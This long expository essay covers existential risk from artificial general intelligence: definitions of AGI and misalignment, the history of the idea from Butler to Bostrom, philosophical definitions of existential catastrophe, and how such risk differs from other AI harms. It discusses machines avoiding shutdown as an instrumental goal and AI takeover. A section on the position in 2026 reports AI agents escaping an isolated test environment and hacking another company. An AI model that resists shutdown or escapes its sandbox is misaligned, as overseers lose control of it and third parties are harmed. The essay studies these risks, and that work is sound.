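# Existential risk from artificial general intelligence: its definition, and how it differs from other AI harms

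## What artificial general intelligence and existential risk mean

Existential risk from artificial general intelligence is the chance that machines able to match or outdo human thinking will end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The worry is older than the electronic computer. Philosophers, computer scientists, AI companies and governments disagree about how large the risk is, and often about what would count as such an outcome. Much of the disagreement is between people who use the same words for different things, so assessing the risk requires defining some terms.

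### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that performs at least as well as humans on most or all cognitive tasks. These tasks involve reasoning, planning, learning and using language, but not physical work such as lifting or welding. In 2017 Google's program AlphaZero taught itself the board game Go and passed human ability within hours, but it could not draft a contract. Engineers call such a system narrow. An AGI would apply what it learned in one field to another, and it would handle new problems without its makers rebuilding it each time. It would not have to be conscious, since the definition concerns only how well the system performs.

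Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 when discussing automated military production, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it around 2002. Its definition is imprecise, because "most or all" covers a wide range and "humans" might mean typical adults or the best specialists in each field. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree on whether it is an AGI. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single threshold with a series of levels, in which a "competent" AGI outperforms half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks and a "superhuman" one outperforms all of them. By that year, some researchers already held that early forms of AGI existed.

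AGI would roughly match human ability, while a superintelligence would greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, including scientific creativity and social skill. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) makes the same distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She adds that in the traditional arguments, existential risk comes from one or the other, while some writers think a system with extreme but narrow powers would be dangerous enough to pose such a risk. "Risk from AGI" is therefore a conventional label that fits some of these scenarios only loosely.

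Writers on the subject often move easily from AGI to superintelligence because many of them expect the gap between the two to close quickly. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compares AI development to a train that may run straight through the human-level station without slowing down. One reason to expect a short gap is that people can copy software and run it on faster or additional hardware, which they cannot do with a brain. This does not prove that the gap will be short, because we can infer little from parity with people about how hard the next improvement will be. Bostrom also notes that early researchers expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date then receded by one year every year. He reasonably adds that past overprediction does not make such machines impossible.

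### Misalignment

Most writers worry about misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. High capability alone does not make a machine dangerous.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives a simple example. Someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns the solar system into a giant computer to get the answer, killing the person who asked. The machine hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense, since more computing power does help with a hard calculation and the person did want the calculation done. But the person also wanted to go on living, and wanted many other things that the instructions left out. Bostrom's explanation is that the designers mistakenly made a subgoal, something useful only as a means, into a final goal.

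Kasirzadeh sets out two general claims behind the example. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent machine might have a trivial or harmful aim. If that is right, greater intelligence will not by itself cure misalignment, because a machine could understand what its users meant and still not pursue it. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals call for similar intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, since a machine built to prove theorems cannot prove them once it is switched off. On this view, the harm is a by-product of pursuing a harmless goal and involves no malice.

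The computer scientist Yann LeCun disputes the second claim, arguing that superintelligent machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless somebody programs one in. The counterargument is that nobody needs to program it in if staying switched on is useful for whatever else the machine is doing. Whether real systems reason this way is an empirical question that a thought experiment cannot settle. Bostrom's example also explicitly assumes that the machine's intellectual advantage gives it the power to dismantle a solar system. The example illustrates what misalignment is, but it provides no evidence about how likely misalignment is or how much damage a misaligned system could do.

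People also discuss routes to disaster that don't involve misalignment. An AI that does exactly what it is told can serve a would-be dictator as readily as anyone else, and some experts fear a permanent tyranny built on obedient AI about as much as they fear disobedient AI.

### What "risk" means

"Risk" looks like the easy word in the phrase, but Kasirzadeh finds at least four uses of it. People use it for an unwanted event that may occur, as when they call an AI takeover (AI systems gaining control of the world against the will of humans) a risk. They use it for the cause of such an event; in her example, insufficient testing is a risk in deploying generative AI. They also use it for the event's probability, so that the risk of a language model answering a query incorrectly might be about 5%. And in statistics and insurance it often means an expected cost, the probability multiplied by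 the size of the loss. Her illustration here is medical. Suppose that a model gives incorrect advice in 1% of consultations and that the average liability claim is $500,000. The expected cost is then

0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000 per consultation.

From here on, "risk" means probability. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, and an existential risk is the probability that it happens. "Risk" can also mean expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. That definition is useful for some purposes, but it would require putting a number on how bad the end of humanity would be. If that number is large enough, even a tiny probability gives an alarming result, so arithmetic would settle a question that should be open to argument.

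The literature does not always use the term this way. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as a kind of threat, and Kasirzadeh works mainly with causes while officially remaining neutral among the four meanings. A writer who says that AI "is" an existential risk may mean only that it could cause a catastrophe, which could be true whether the probability is one in ten or one in a million.

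The 5% error rate in Kasirzadeh's example is a frequency, which anyone can measure by asking the model a thousand questions and counting the wrong answers. No one can measure the probability of the end of humanity this way. Bostrom treats it as subjective, a best estimate given the knowledge available at the time. His example is the first atomic bomb test, before which there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but on Bostrom's account the test still carried an existential risk because people at the time could not be sure. An estimate of the risk from AGI therefore depends on our evidence as well as on the machines, and it can change a lot when someone learns something new, even if the machines stay the same. Kasirzadeh notes that data on unprecedented events are scarce or unreliable, so a precise figure can look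 better founded than it is.

In the narrow sense, an existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity. The wide sense also includes events that people survive but that permanently destroy most of humanity's prospects. Philosophers usually use the wide sense, though its exact wording raises problems.

### From Butler to Bostrom

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, later the author of the novel *Erewhon*, wrote to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied the then new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and he argued that people were building their own successors as the dominant creatures on Earth. Each year, he wrote, people gave machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to machines what intellect had been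 to the human race.

Butler contributed this idea of succession, in which humans lose first place to something they have made. In his letter to The Press, humans survive and become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", well fed and probably better off than before. The machines treat humans kindly because they need humans to build, feed and repair them. Butler saw that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. He recommended destroying every machine immediately, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this.

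Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), lists Butler's letter under machine intelligence as an existential risk to humanity. That is right only in the wide sense of the term, because Butler forecasts that humans will survive as something like contented domestic animals. A reader who cares only about survival might find little to object to in that forecast.

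The mathematician Alan Turing returned to the theme in two talks for BBC radio in 1951. Butler had spoken of "the course of ages", but Turing thought the change could be quick. Once machines had begun to think, he said in a passage quoted by lukeprog, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so at some stage people would have to expect them to take control, as Butler's novel described. In the other talk, Turing compared this prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, which doesn't worry people because it would take millions of years. He said intelligent machines would probably come within the next millennium if they came at all. Historians still disagree about how much he was joking.

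In 1965 I. J. Good, who had been the chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, supplied a mechanism in an argument that Bostrom reprints. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

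Good's claim that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is the weak point in his argument. His premises establish that the machine could improve on its own design, but not that each improvement would make the next one easier, or even leave it equally hard. If each improvement makes the next one harder, the process might slow drastically after a few rounds.

Good was at different times optimistic and pessimistic about intelligent machines. In 1959, lukeprog notes, he named two possible results: Utopia and "the extermination of the human race". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. By 1970 he was explaining that a power switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them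 with robots. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good revised his 1965 claim in biographical notes of 1998. Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

None of these writers had a general category for the danger. Bostrom provided one in 2002, when he named and defined existential risks and listed "badly programmed superintelligence" alongside nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroid impacts. This made it possible to compare the dangers, though not precisely. Bostrom ranked his sudden extinction scenarios roughly by probability, and superintelligence came fourth, one place below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. He offered the ranking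 only as a basis for discussion.

Twelve years later, in his book *Superintelligence*, he argued that such a machine could escape human control. He started from the idea that humans dominate other animals because of distinctive abilities of the human brain. He also took up the practical problem of how humans, who get to make the first move, could set the initial conditions well enough to survive what follows. Kasirzadeh credits Bostrom with the systematic treatment, but traces the earlier discussions after 2000 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed the ideas informally and largely outside academic journals.

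Turing cited Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Bostrom quotes Good, so the similar conclusions they reached over a century and a half belong to one line of thought. It became more exact over time, but its age is not evidence that it is true.

### The position in December 2026

Such machines are now much closer. AI companies run their models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on November 5, 2026 that the pace of model improvement at Anthropic had roughly doubled since late 2025, mostly because AI agents were helping with the research. This is a partial version of Good's loop, because people are still involved. The futurist Ramez Naam objected that outsiders cannot check the finding, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot. Sentinel, a forecasting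 group, expects superhuman AI around 2028. Human control of AI has not obviously kept pace. During tests between May and July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI understood what had happened only afterwards. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said in September that existing models pose a low risk, but that there is no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

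None of this settles whether an existential catastrophe is likely. Three questions have to be answered first: which outcomes are bad and permanent enough to count as existential, why this risk should be set apart from AI's other harms instead of ranked with them on one scale, and whether AGI could cause such an outcome.

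## How philosophers define an existential risk

Philosophers agree that an asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe and that a bad recession would not. They disagree about borderline cases, which matter a great deal with AI. A machine that took control of the world might kill everyone, but it might also keep people alive without any say in their future, or replace them with beings that live better than they did.

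### Extinction alone

The narrowest definition covers only extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord phrase it as an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They see its appeal, because extinction is a natural place to draw a line and the word has a clear meaning.

Defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction needs some refinement. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. She also objects to tying it to the Earth, which people might leave, or to the biological species, since our descendants could evolve into another species without anything going wrong. Her revised definition is the premature extinction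 of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

The repaired definition still has the main problem, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate with a story. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe was the eruption, not the takeover. But the takeover caused most of the harm, because once the regime was secure, extinction was only a matter of time. Greaves adds cases in which extinction need not come early, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning.

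### Lost potential

In 2002 Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its ...". The loss of potential must be both permanent and drastic. Bostrom says a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Humanity could not recover from a tyranny it could never escape, so on his definition the existential catastrophe would happen when that regime took over.

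Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the structure of the earlier definition but wrote of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". He also sorted the possible failures by their relation to technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it. It might also reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it without such flaws and later ruin its prospects.

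Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves considers this definition essentially equivalent to Bostrom's. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because it would itself destroy that potential. Like Bostrom, he means a permanent loss.

The word "potential" is hard to define. Greaves objects to defining it as the value of the best future still possible, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom, so by this definition humanity would never lose any potential.

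Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a less exotic case, a second global tyranny from which there is a slight chance of escape. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, yet people have all the same reasons to avoid this regime as the first. Bostrom's wording leaves it unclear whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe. Denying that it is one seems wrong, but calling it one seems odd if people later escape, since the loss then wasn't permanent.

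Greaves also considers interpreting humanity's potential as what it could expect if it behaved as well as possible. She rejects this reading because many of the worst scenarios, including dictatorships, involve humanity behaving badly, and assuming good behavior rules them out.

### Lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The expected value of the future is the average value of all the ways it could go, weighted by their probabilities. "Value" means whatever we care about and want in the world.

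Suppose that a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0, and that the chance of escape is 5%. After the takeover the expected value is

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5.

The takeover has cut expected value from 100 to 5, so it is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, whether or not people eventually escape. If the regime later closes off the last way out, expected value falls from 5 to 0. This is a second existential catastrophe because it removes all the remaining expected value, even though that was only 5 points of the original 100.

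If people escape, expected value rises from 5 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential "eucatastrophe", J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The takeover still counts as a catastrophe, even though the escape later made up for the loss.

The definition leaves open how large a "large fraction" must be. Greaves mentions 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable. The takeover with a 5% chance of escape meets both thresholds. If the chance of escape were 30%, the takeover would destroy 70% of expected value and meet only the 50% threshold. The result also depends on the value of life under the regime. Greaves sets the zero of the scale at immediate, painless extinction, and people under a dictatorship may have lives worth living. If their future is worth 20 and a future after escape is worth 100, the expected value after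 the takeover is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20 = 24. The loss is then 76%, which also falls between the two thresholds. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the regime and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts this because the concept is already vague.

### What happened and what was to be expected

An event can also be judged by its actual results. On this definition, which philosophers call *ex post*, an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact causes the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves thinks this is reasonable, though it means that people living under a regime with a 1% chance of falling can be only 99% sure that its takeover was an existential catastrophe.

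Greaves's other worry is that trivial acts can count as existential catastrophes when judged by their results. For example, helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, and a century later one of the people born as a result might found a permanent world dictatorship. She finds this a little strange but possibly harmless, because nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship and refusing to help might just as easily have led to disaster.

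Judging by expectations, or *ex ante*, solves the problem about the road but raises one about evidence. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship uses powerful AI to take over and make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows that the rule is permanent. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If the chance of success on their evidence is 40%, expected value is 40, and it drops to 0 when they learn the truth. If any event that lowers expected value on the available evidence counts as an existential catastrophe, then learning the truth was one. That seems wrong, because the discovery only informed people of a disaster that had already happened.

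Greaves's solution, taken from decision theory, is to ask what difference an event would make if everything it doesn't cause were held fixed. This is called counterfactual imaging. Discovering the lock-in doesn't cause it, so the discovery counts as harmless, while the takeover does not. Another solution is to use objective chances instead of probabilities based on anyone's evidence, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord intend. John F. Kennedy seems to have meant something like an objective chance when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. Greaves thinks this could work, but it requires choosing the level of description, such as politics or psychology, at which the chances are defined.

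She favors a definition based on the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, judged on the available evidence, but considers the *ex post* version a respectable alternative. The choice matters somewhat in practice for AI, because control could pass to machines well before anyone has evidence that people cannot take it back.

### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. He sees no reason to think that what we should value matches the boundaries of a biological species. It need not be a catastrophe if our descendants change so much that they can no longer interbreed with people like us, and he suggests that permanently preventing such a change might be a catastrophe. Ord also counts any new moral agents that humans create as part of "humanity".

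This broad meaning makes it hard to say what is wrong with some AI takeovers. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) describes two puzzles. In one, the problem of good extinction, our descendants evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species. *Homo sapiens* is then extinct, so anyone who equates existential catastrophe with the end of the species must call this good outcome a catastrophe.

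In the problem of bad extinction, engineers copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copy multiplies, and the copies improve themselves until they are superintelligent. They kill every human being, then colonize the cosmos and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life has neither died out nor lost its potential, so under Bostrom's 2002 definition no existential catastrophe has occurred. Someone could object by citing the word "desirable" in the 2013 version, but only if they were prepared to say that the killers' civilization is worth less than ours would have been.

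The research organization Forethought notes in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that if only the survival of human-originating civilization mattered, there would be no case for work on AI alignment, because an AI that wiped out humans would continue that civilization.

Greaves thinks AI could replace humans without this being a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. Even replacement by machines that feel nothing might not be a catastrophe if those machines created large numbers of other beings with good lives. On this view, whether an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe depends partly on whether machines can be conscious, which nobody knows. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further, arguing that if artificial beings would live significantly better lives than humans, we should engineer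 our own extinction to free up resources for them.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that humanity would end if machines replaced us, even if the machines could do everything we can. She starts with cases in which the species survives but, she suspects, most people would say that humanity is over. In one, a single man and woman outlive a disaster and can never rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. She infers that humanity is more than a collection of living humans. But she denies that reason and culture are enough without living humans, and settles on a definition that combines human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing.

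Her reason, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that it matters to us which species makes the discoveries and writes the music, even if it doesn't matter to the universe. This explains why many people see replacement as a loss. It is less clear that a preference for our own kind should settle the question, since the beings who replaced us would have interests too. Including flourishing in the definition also leads to an awkward conclusion in another case, where everyone lives a wretched life under a world tyranny. Finneron-Burns has to say that humanity has already ended, even though people are still alive.

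Torres tentatively suggests defining the victims as the present population, or any future population that we care about. This solves both puzzles, but people who care about different future populations will then count different events as existential catastrophes.

### Futures full of suffering

Some writers worry more about a future full of suffering than about extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, possibly far more than in all of human history. It treats them as a special class of existential risk.

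A definition confined to extinction leaves these futures out, since somebody has to be alive to suffer. The expected-value definition includes them easily. Suppose that the tyranny with a 5% chance of escape is so cruel that a future under it is worth −50. The expected value after the takeover is then

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (−50) = −42.5,

so the loss is greater than the 100 that extinction would have cost.

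Greaves includes the word "permanent" in her definition to exclude suffering that is vast but temporary. She imagines a sadist who creates an enormous number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The damage could equal that of extinction, but it ends, whereas in the cases that worry people in practice, things stay bad. Torres thinks permanence is too strict a test because it excludes a civilization that lies in ruins for a billion years and then recovers.

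Greaves counts an event as existential if it is about as bad as premature extinction or worse. This definition works only if premature extinction is very bad. Some people deny that it is, because they give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness or because they think other animals would be better off without us. Greaves observes that these people would probably still want a word for a permanent global tyranny.

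Bostrom has changed his position on whether extinction must be bad to count as an existential catastrophe. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, collective suicide would not be an existential disaster. By 2013 he counted all premature extinction as existential catastrophe, even though some theories of value might judge it relatively benign. The later definition is easier to apply, but it means that an existential catastrophe in this technical sense might not be bad.

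### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Anyone studying how AI might cause such an outcome needs something more concrete than lost value. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints:

- Human extinction, in which no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain.
- Irreversible civilizational collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization.
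- Permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, along with any realistic means of getting it back.

The well-fed human pets that Samuel Butler imagined would be disempowered but neither extinct nor poor. The endpoints can overlap and need not occur in a particular order.

Extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment each need their own explanation, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, an AI that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further means of killing the survivors to cause extinction. To show that a collapse is irreversible, one has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild, and a long dark age doesn't prove that they couldn't. Disempowerment may involve no disaster. People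 might hand over one decision after another to machines, each time for a good reason, until the institutions through which they could change course no longer worked. Heavy reliance on AI might be evidence for disempowerment, but it would be almost no evidence for extinction.

The difference also affects the arithmetic. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total probability of an existential outcome into a part that involves a civilization-scale catastrophe and a part that doesn't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and that humanity would have a 95% chance of avoiding all three endpoints if it did. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance of an existential outcome without any such catastrophe, through gradual disempowerment for example. The total is

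0.10 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.025,

or 2.5%. An analyst who considered only catastrophes would have found 0.5% and missed four-fifths of the risk.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a low chance of recovery from no chance. By their definition, people with a 5% chance of escaping a regime are not yet permanently disempowered, although for Cotton-Barratt and Ord the existential catastrophe has already happened. Neither definition is wrong. One based on expected value is better for deciding what to prevent, and one based on a named endpoint is better for checking whether an argument reaches its conclusion. But a writer who shows only that recovery is unlikely has not shown that the loss is permanent.

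### The complaint that the wide sense is vague

Torres argues that no facts settle what "potential" means. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to outgrow their present biology, may measure it by economic growth and computing power. An anarcho-primitivist may think humanity would fulfill its potential by returning to hunting and gathering. "Intelligent life" raises a similar problem. If a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees, it wouldn't be obvious whether intelligent life had survived.

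Bostrom's classification partly supports the complaint. It would count a society as permanently stagnant if its technology stopped advancing for good somewhat above today's level, even if everyone in it were content. Beard and Torres write in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that the first wave of research on existential risk rested on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. A reader who doesn't share that worldview has good reason to reject technological maturity as the standard. But the expected-value definition doesn't depend on that standard, since a primitivist can use the same formula with different values.

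Greaves replies that people discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, so it is unsurprising that values enter the definition. Apart from extinction, she knows of no existing definition that avoids value judgments. Sienicki and Sienicki largely use descriptive terms instead, which makes their definition narrower and easier to check, but they concede that deciding which forms of human influence are "meaningful" is partly a value judgment.

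Writing from outside philosophy, Sebastian Benthall (2026) objects to the phrase he uses as his title, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. The phrase comes from the AI researcher Samuel Marks, and Benthall finds it grimly funny because he can't tell which outcomes are supposed to be similar to human extinction. He analyzes risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and how vulnerable that value is. For extinction, the exposure is all the human life that would otherwise have been lived. He says that people who warn that AI will dominate humanity are describing a different exposure, and need to explain separately how vulnerable humanity is to domination. He would look for that explanation in the history of people dominating one another and in the supply chains AI depends on.

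His second objection is about causes. If AI helps someone design a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus, which someone might have made a little later without AI. He therefore finds it strange that these warnings cause alarm about AI but not about the world's neglect of epidemiology.

Greaves would say that an outcome is similar to extinction if it destroys about as much expected value, and permanent disempowerment is one candidate. But Benthall is right that when people say "similar outcomes" without naming the outcome, nobody can tell what evidence would count for or against their claim. His point about viruses is a good argument for better public health, but it doesn't affect the definitions, which classify outcomes rather than causes. An AI that brought a lethal virus forward by ten years would also have removed ten years of time to prepare for it.

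Cotton-Barratt and Ord favor the wide concept of existential risk but advise saying "extinction risk" wherever that term will do, because "existential risk" is jargon and everyone understands extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki follow a similar rule. From here on, "extinction risk" means the chance that no humans remain alive, and "existential risk" keeps its wide sense.

### Losses short of catastrophe

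Even in the wide sense, a loss counts as existential only if it destroys most of humanity's prospects. Forethought has recently questioned whether there should be such a threshold. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* suggests that in practice people often use "existential catastrophe" for anything that soon locks in a future of almost no value, with or without extinction. This usage leaves out futures that are permanently worse than they could have been but still have considerable value.

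Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", that tells people acting for humanity's good to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which following this rule would leave the world worse off. In the example, terrorists armed with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate this risk, but it would also lock in some authoritarian control and make the future permanently 5% less valuable. Someone following maxipok would choose the government, even though, if the future is worth 100, its expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and only 95 with it.

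The rule would be safe if futures fell into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other nearly as good as possible. Bostrom himself has written that the concept of existential risk is less useful if they don't. One argument for clustering is that any decent civilization will eventually work out what is good and pursue it. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might work out what is good and not care. Another argument is that value has an upper limit, so most futures in which humanity survives end up close to it. But there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, so futures could still vary widely below zero. Several groups might also divide up space, with only some using their share well, so the total value could fall anywhere between the two clusters. Forethought proposes paying attention to any "grand challenge" that could change the expected value of the future by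 at least 0.1%.

Commenters on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the argument posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, were only partly persuaded. One objected that maxipok was never more than a rule of thumb, and should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with rival rules. The same commenter defended a weaker kind of clustering, in which most of the harmful arrangements that could become permanent would leave the future with less than a tenth of its possible value, and so would count as existential catastrophes under any of the wide definitions. Another thought that agreement would be harder without maxipok, since the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world even if they disagreed completely about what to do with it.

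## What separates existential risk from other AI harms

Existential risk differs from other AI harms in how many people it reaches and whether they can recover. A harm can be extreme in one of these respects and mild in the other. Treating existential risk as a separate category doesn't deny that AI has already caused grave harms, a few of which have involved deaths.

### Scope and severity

Bostrom sorted risks this way in 2002. He divided scope into personal, local and global, and severity into endurable and terminal. People recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with the damage. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, leaving them little chance of the sort of life they hoped for, so a lifetime prison sentence is terminal for the prisoner. Bostrom gave an example for every combination except the last, which he marked with an X:

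| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risks) |

The grid leaves out probability. A harm's place on it shows how bad the harm would be, and nothing about how likely it is.

AI harms fall into several of the boxes. Kasirzadeh's survey of AI's social risks cites work by Obermeyer and colleagues on racial bias in an algorithm for managing population health. A patient whom such a system wrongly passes over suffers a personal harm. If it passes over patients of one race throughout a health service, the harm is local, because Bostrom uses "local" for a distinct group as well as a region. Most of those patients may be able to endure the harm, but it is terminal for anyone who dies for lack of treatment.

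The deaths behind the lawsuits against Character.AI, an AI companion service, were personal in scope and terminal in severity. The users who died were minors, Futurism reported in October 2026. AI-assisted cyberattacks, which increased that autumn, had a much wider scope, with victims in many countries. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, so the attacks as a whole look endurable.

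A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be far worse than any of these. About 800 million people would die, roughly ten times as many as in the Second World War, but more than seven billion would remain, about as many as were alive in the mid-2010s. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to end the species, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. The pandemic would therefore be a global harm that humanity could endure, like the thinning of the ozone layer.

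Bostrom wrote that calling a global risk "endurable" does not make it acceptable or minor, though it is an ugly word for 800 million deaths. His examples of endurable risks include a world war fought with conventional weapons, which could be terminal for particular groups even if humanity as a whole recovered.

The pandemic is hard to place on the grid because it is terminal for a tenth of the people it affects and endurable for the rest. In 2013 Bostrom revised the grid, adding two levels of scope above "global", one for harms that affect many generations and one for harms that affect all or nearly all future generations. He also replaced "terminal" with "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. An existential catastrophe has to be crushing for nearly all future generations. The pandemic would be crushing for its victims and would affect their grandchildren's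 lives, but people born a thousand years later could live well.

### Why the last box might need its own rules

By definition, people cannot recover from a harm in the last box. Bostrom's main practical argument is that they therefore cannot manage it by trial and error. Humanity learned to deal with car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl by suffering them and changing its habits afterwards. People have to foresee this kind of harm and take the right precautions before it happens.

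He admits that few institutions can do this, and that clumsy attempts could backfire. Governments might use speculative dangers to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and so increase existential risk overall. This is a serious drawback of the category, because when nobody can test a risk by experience, officials can exaggerate it with little fear of correction.

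Extinction would also make compensation impossible, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. After an ordinary disaster, courts award damages and insurers pay claims, which makes careless people bear some of the cost and helps victims rebuild. This distinction is weaker for existential catastrophes that people survive. Under a permanent tyranny, for example, the victims would still be alive to compensate, though no court could make the regime do it.

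Bostrom adds that a country which reduces existential risk protects all other countries, even those that contribute nothing, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. The same is true of cutting carbon emissions. Existential risk differs in how many of the people who benefit don't exist yet. They might gladly pay the present generation to reduce the risk, but they have no way to do so.

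The loss of those later generations is also the reason that carries the largest numbers. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, that gives

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives,

or ten million billion. He then considers an action that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. Its expected benefit is 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives. If humanity settles other planets or creates conscious software, the figure becomes enormously larger.

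The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whether or not the person already exists. Anyone who accepts all three will find that existential risk outweighs nearly everything else. Much of the disagreement over whether existential risk deserves its own category is about the third assumption.

### Peace, a war that kills 99%, and a war that kills everyone

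In a passage from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone should agree that peace is best and that the war with no survivors is worst. Parfit asks which difference is larger, the one between peace and 99% dead or the one between 99% dead and everyone dead.

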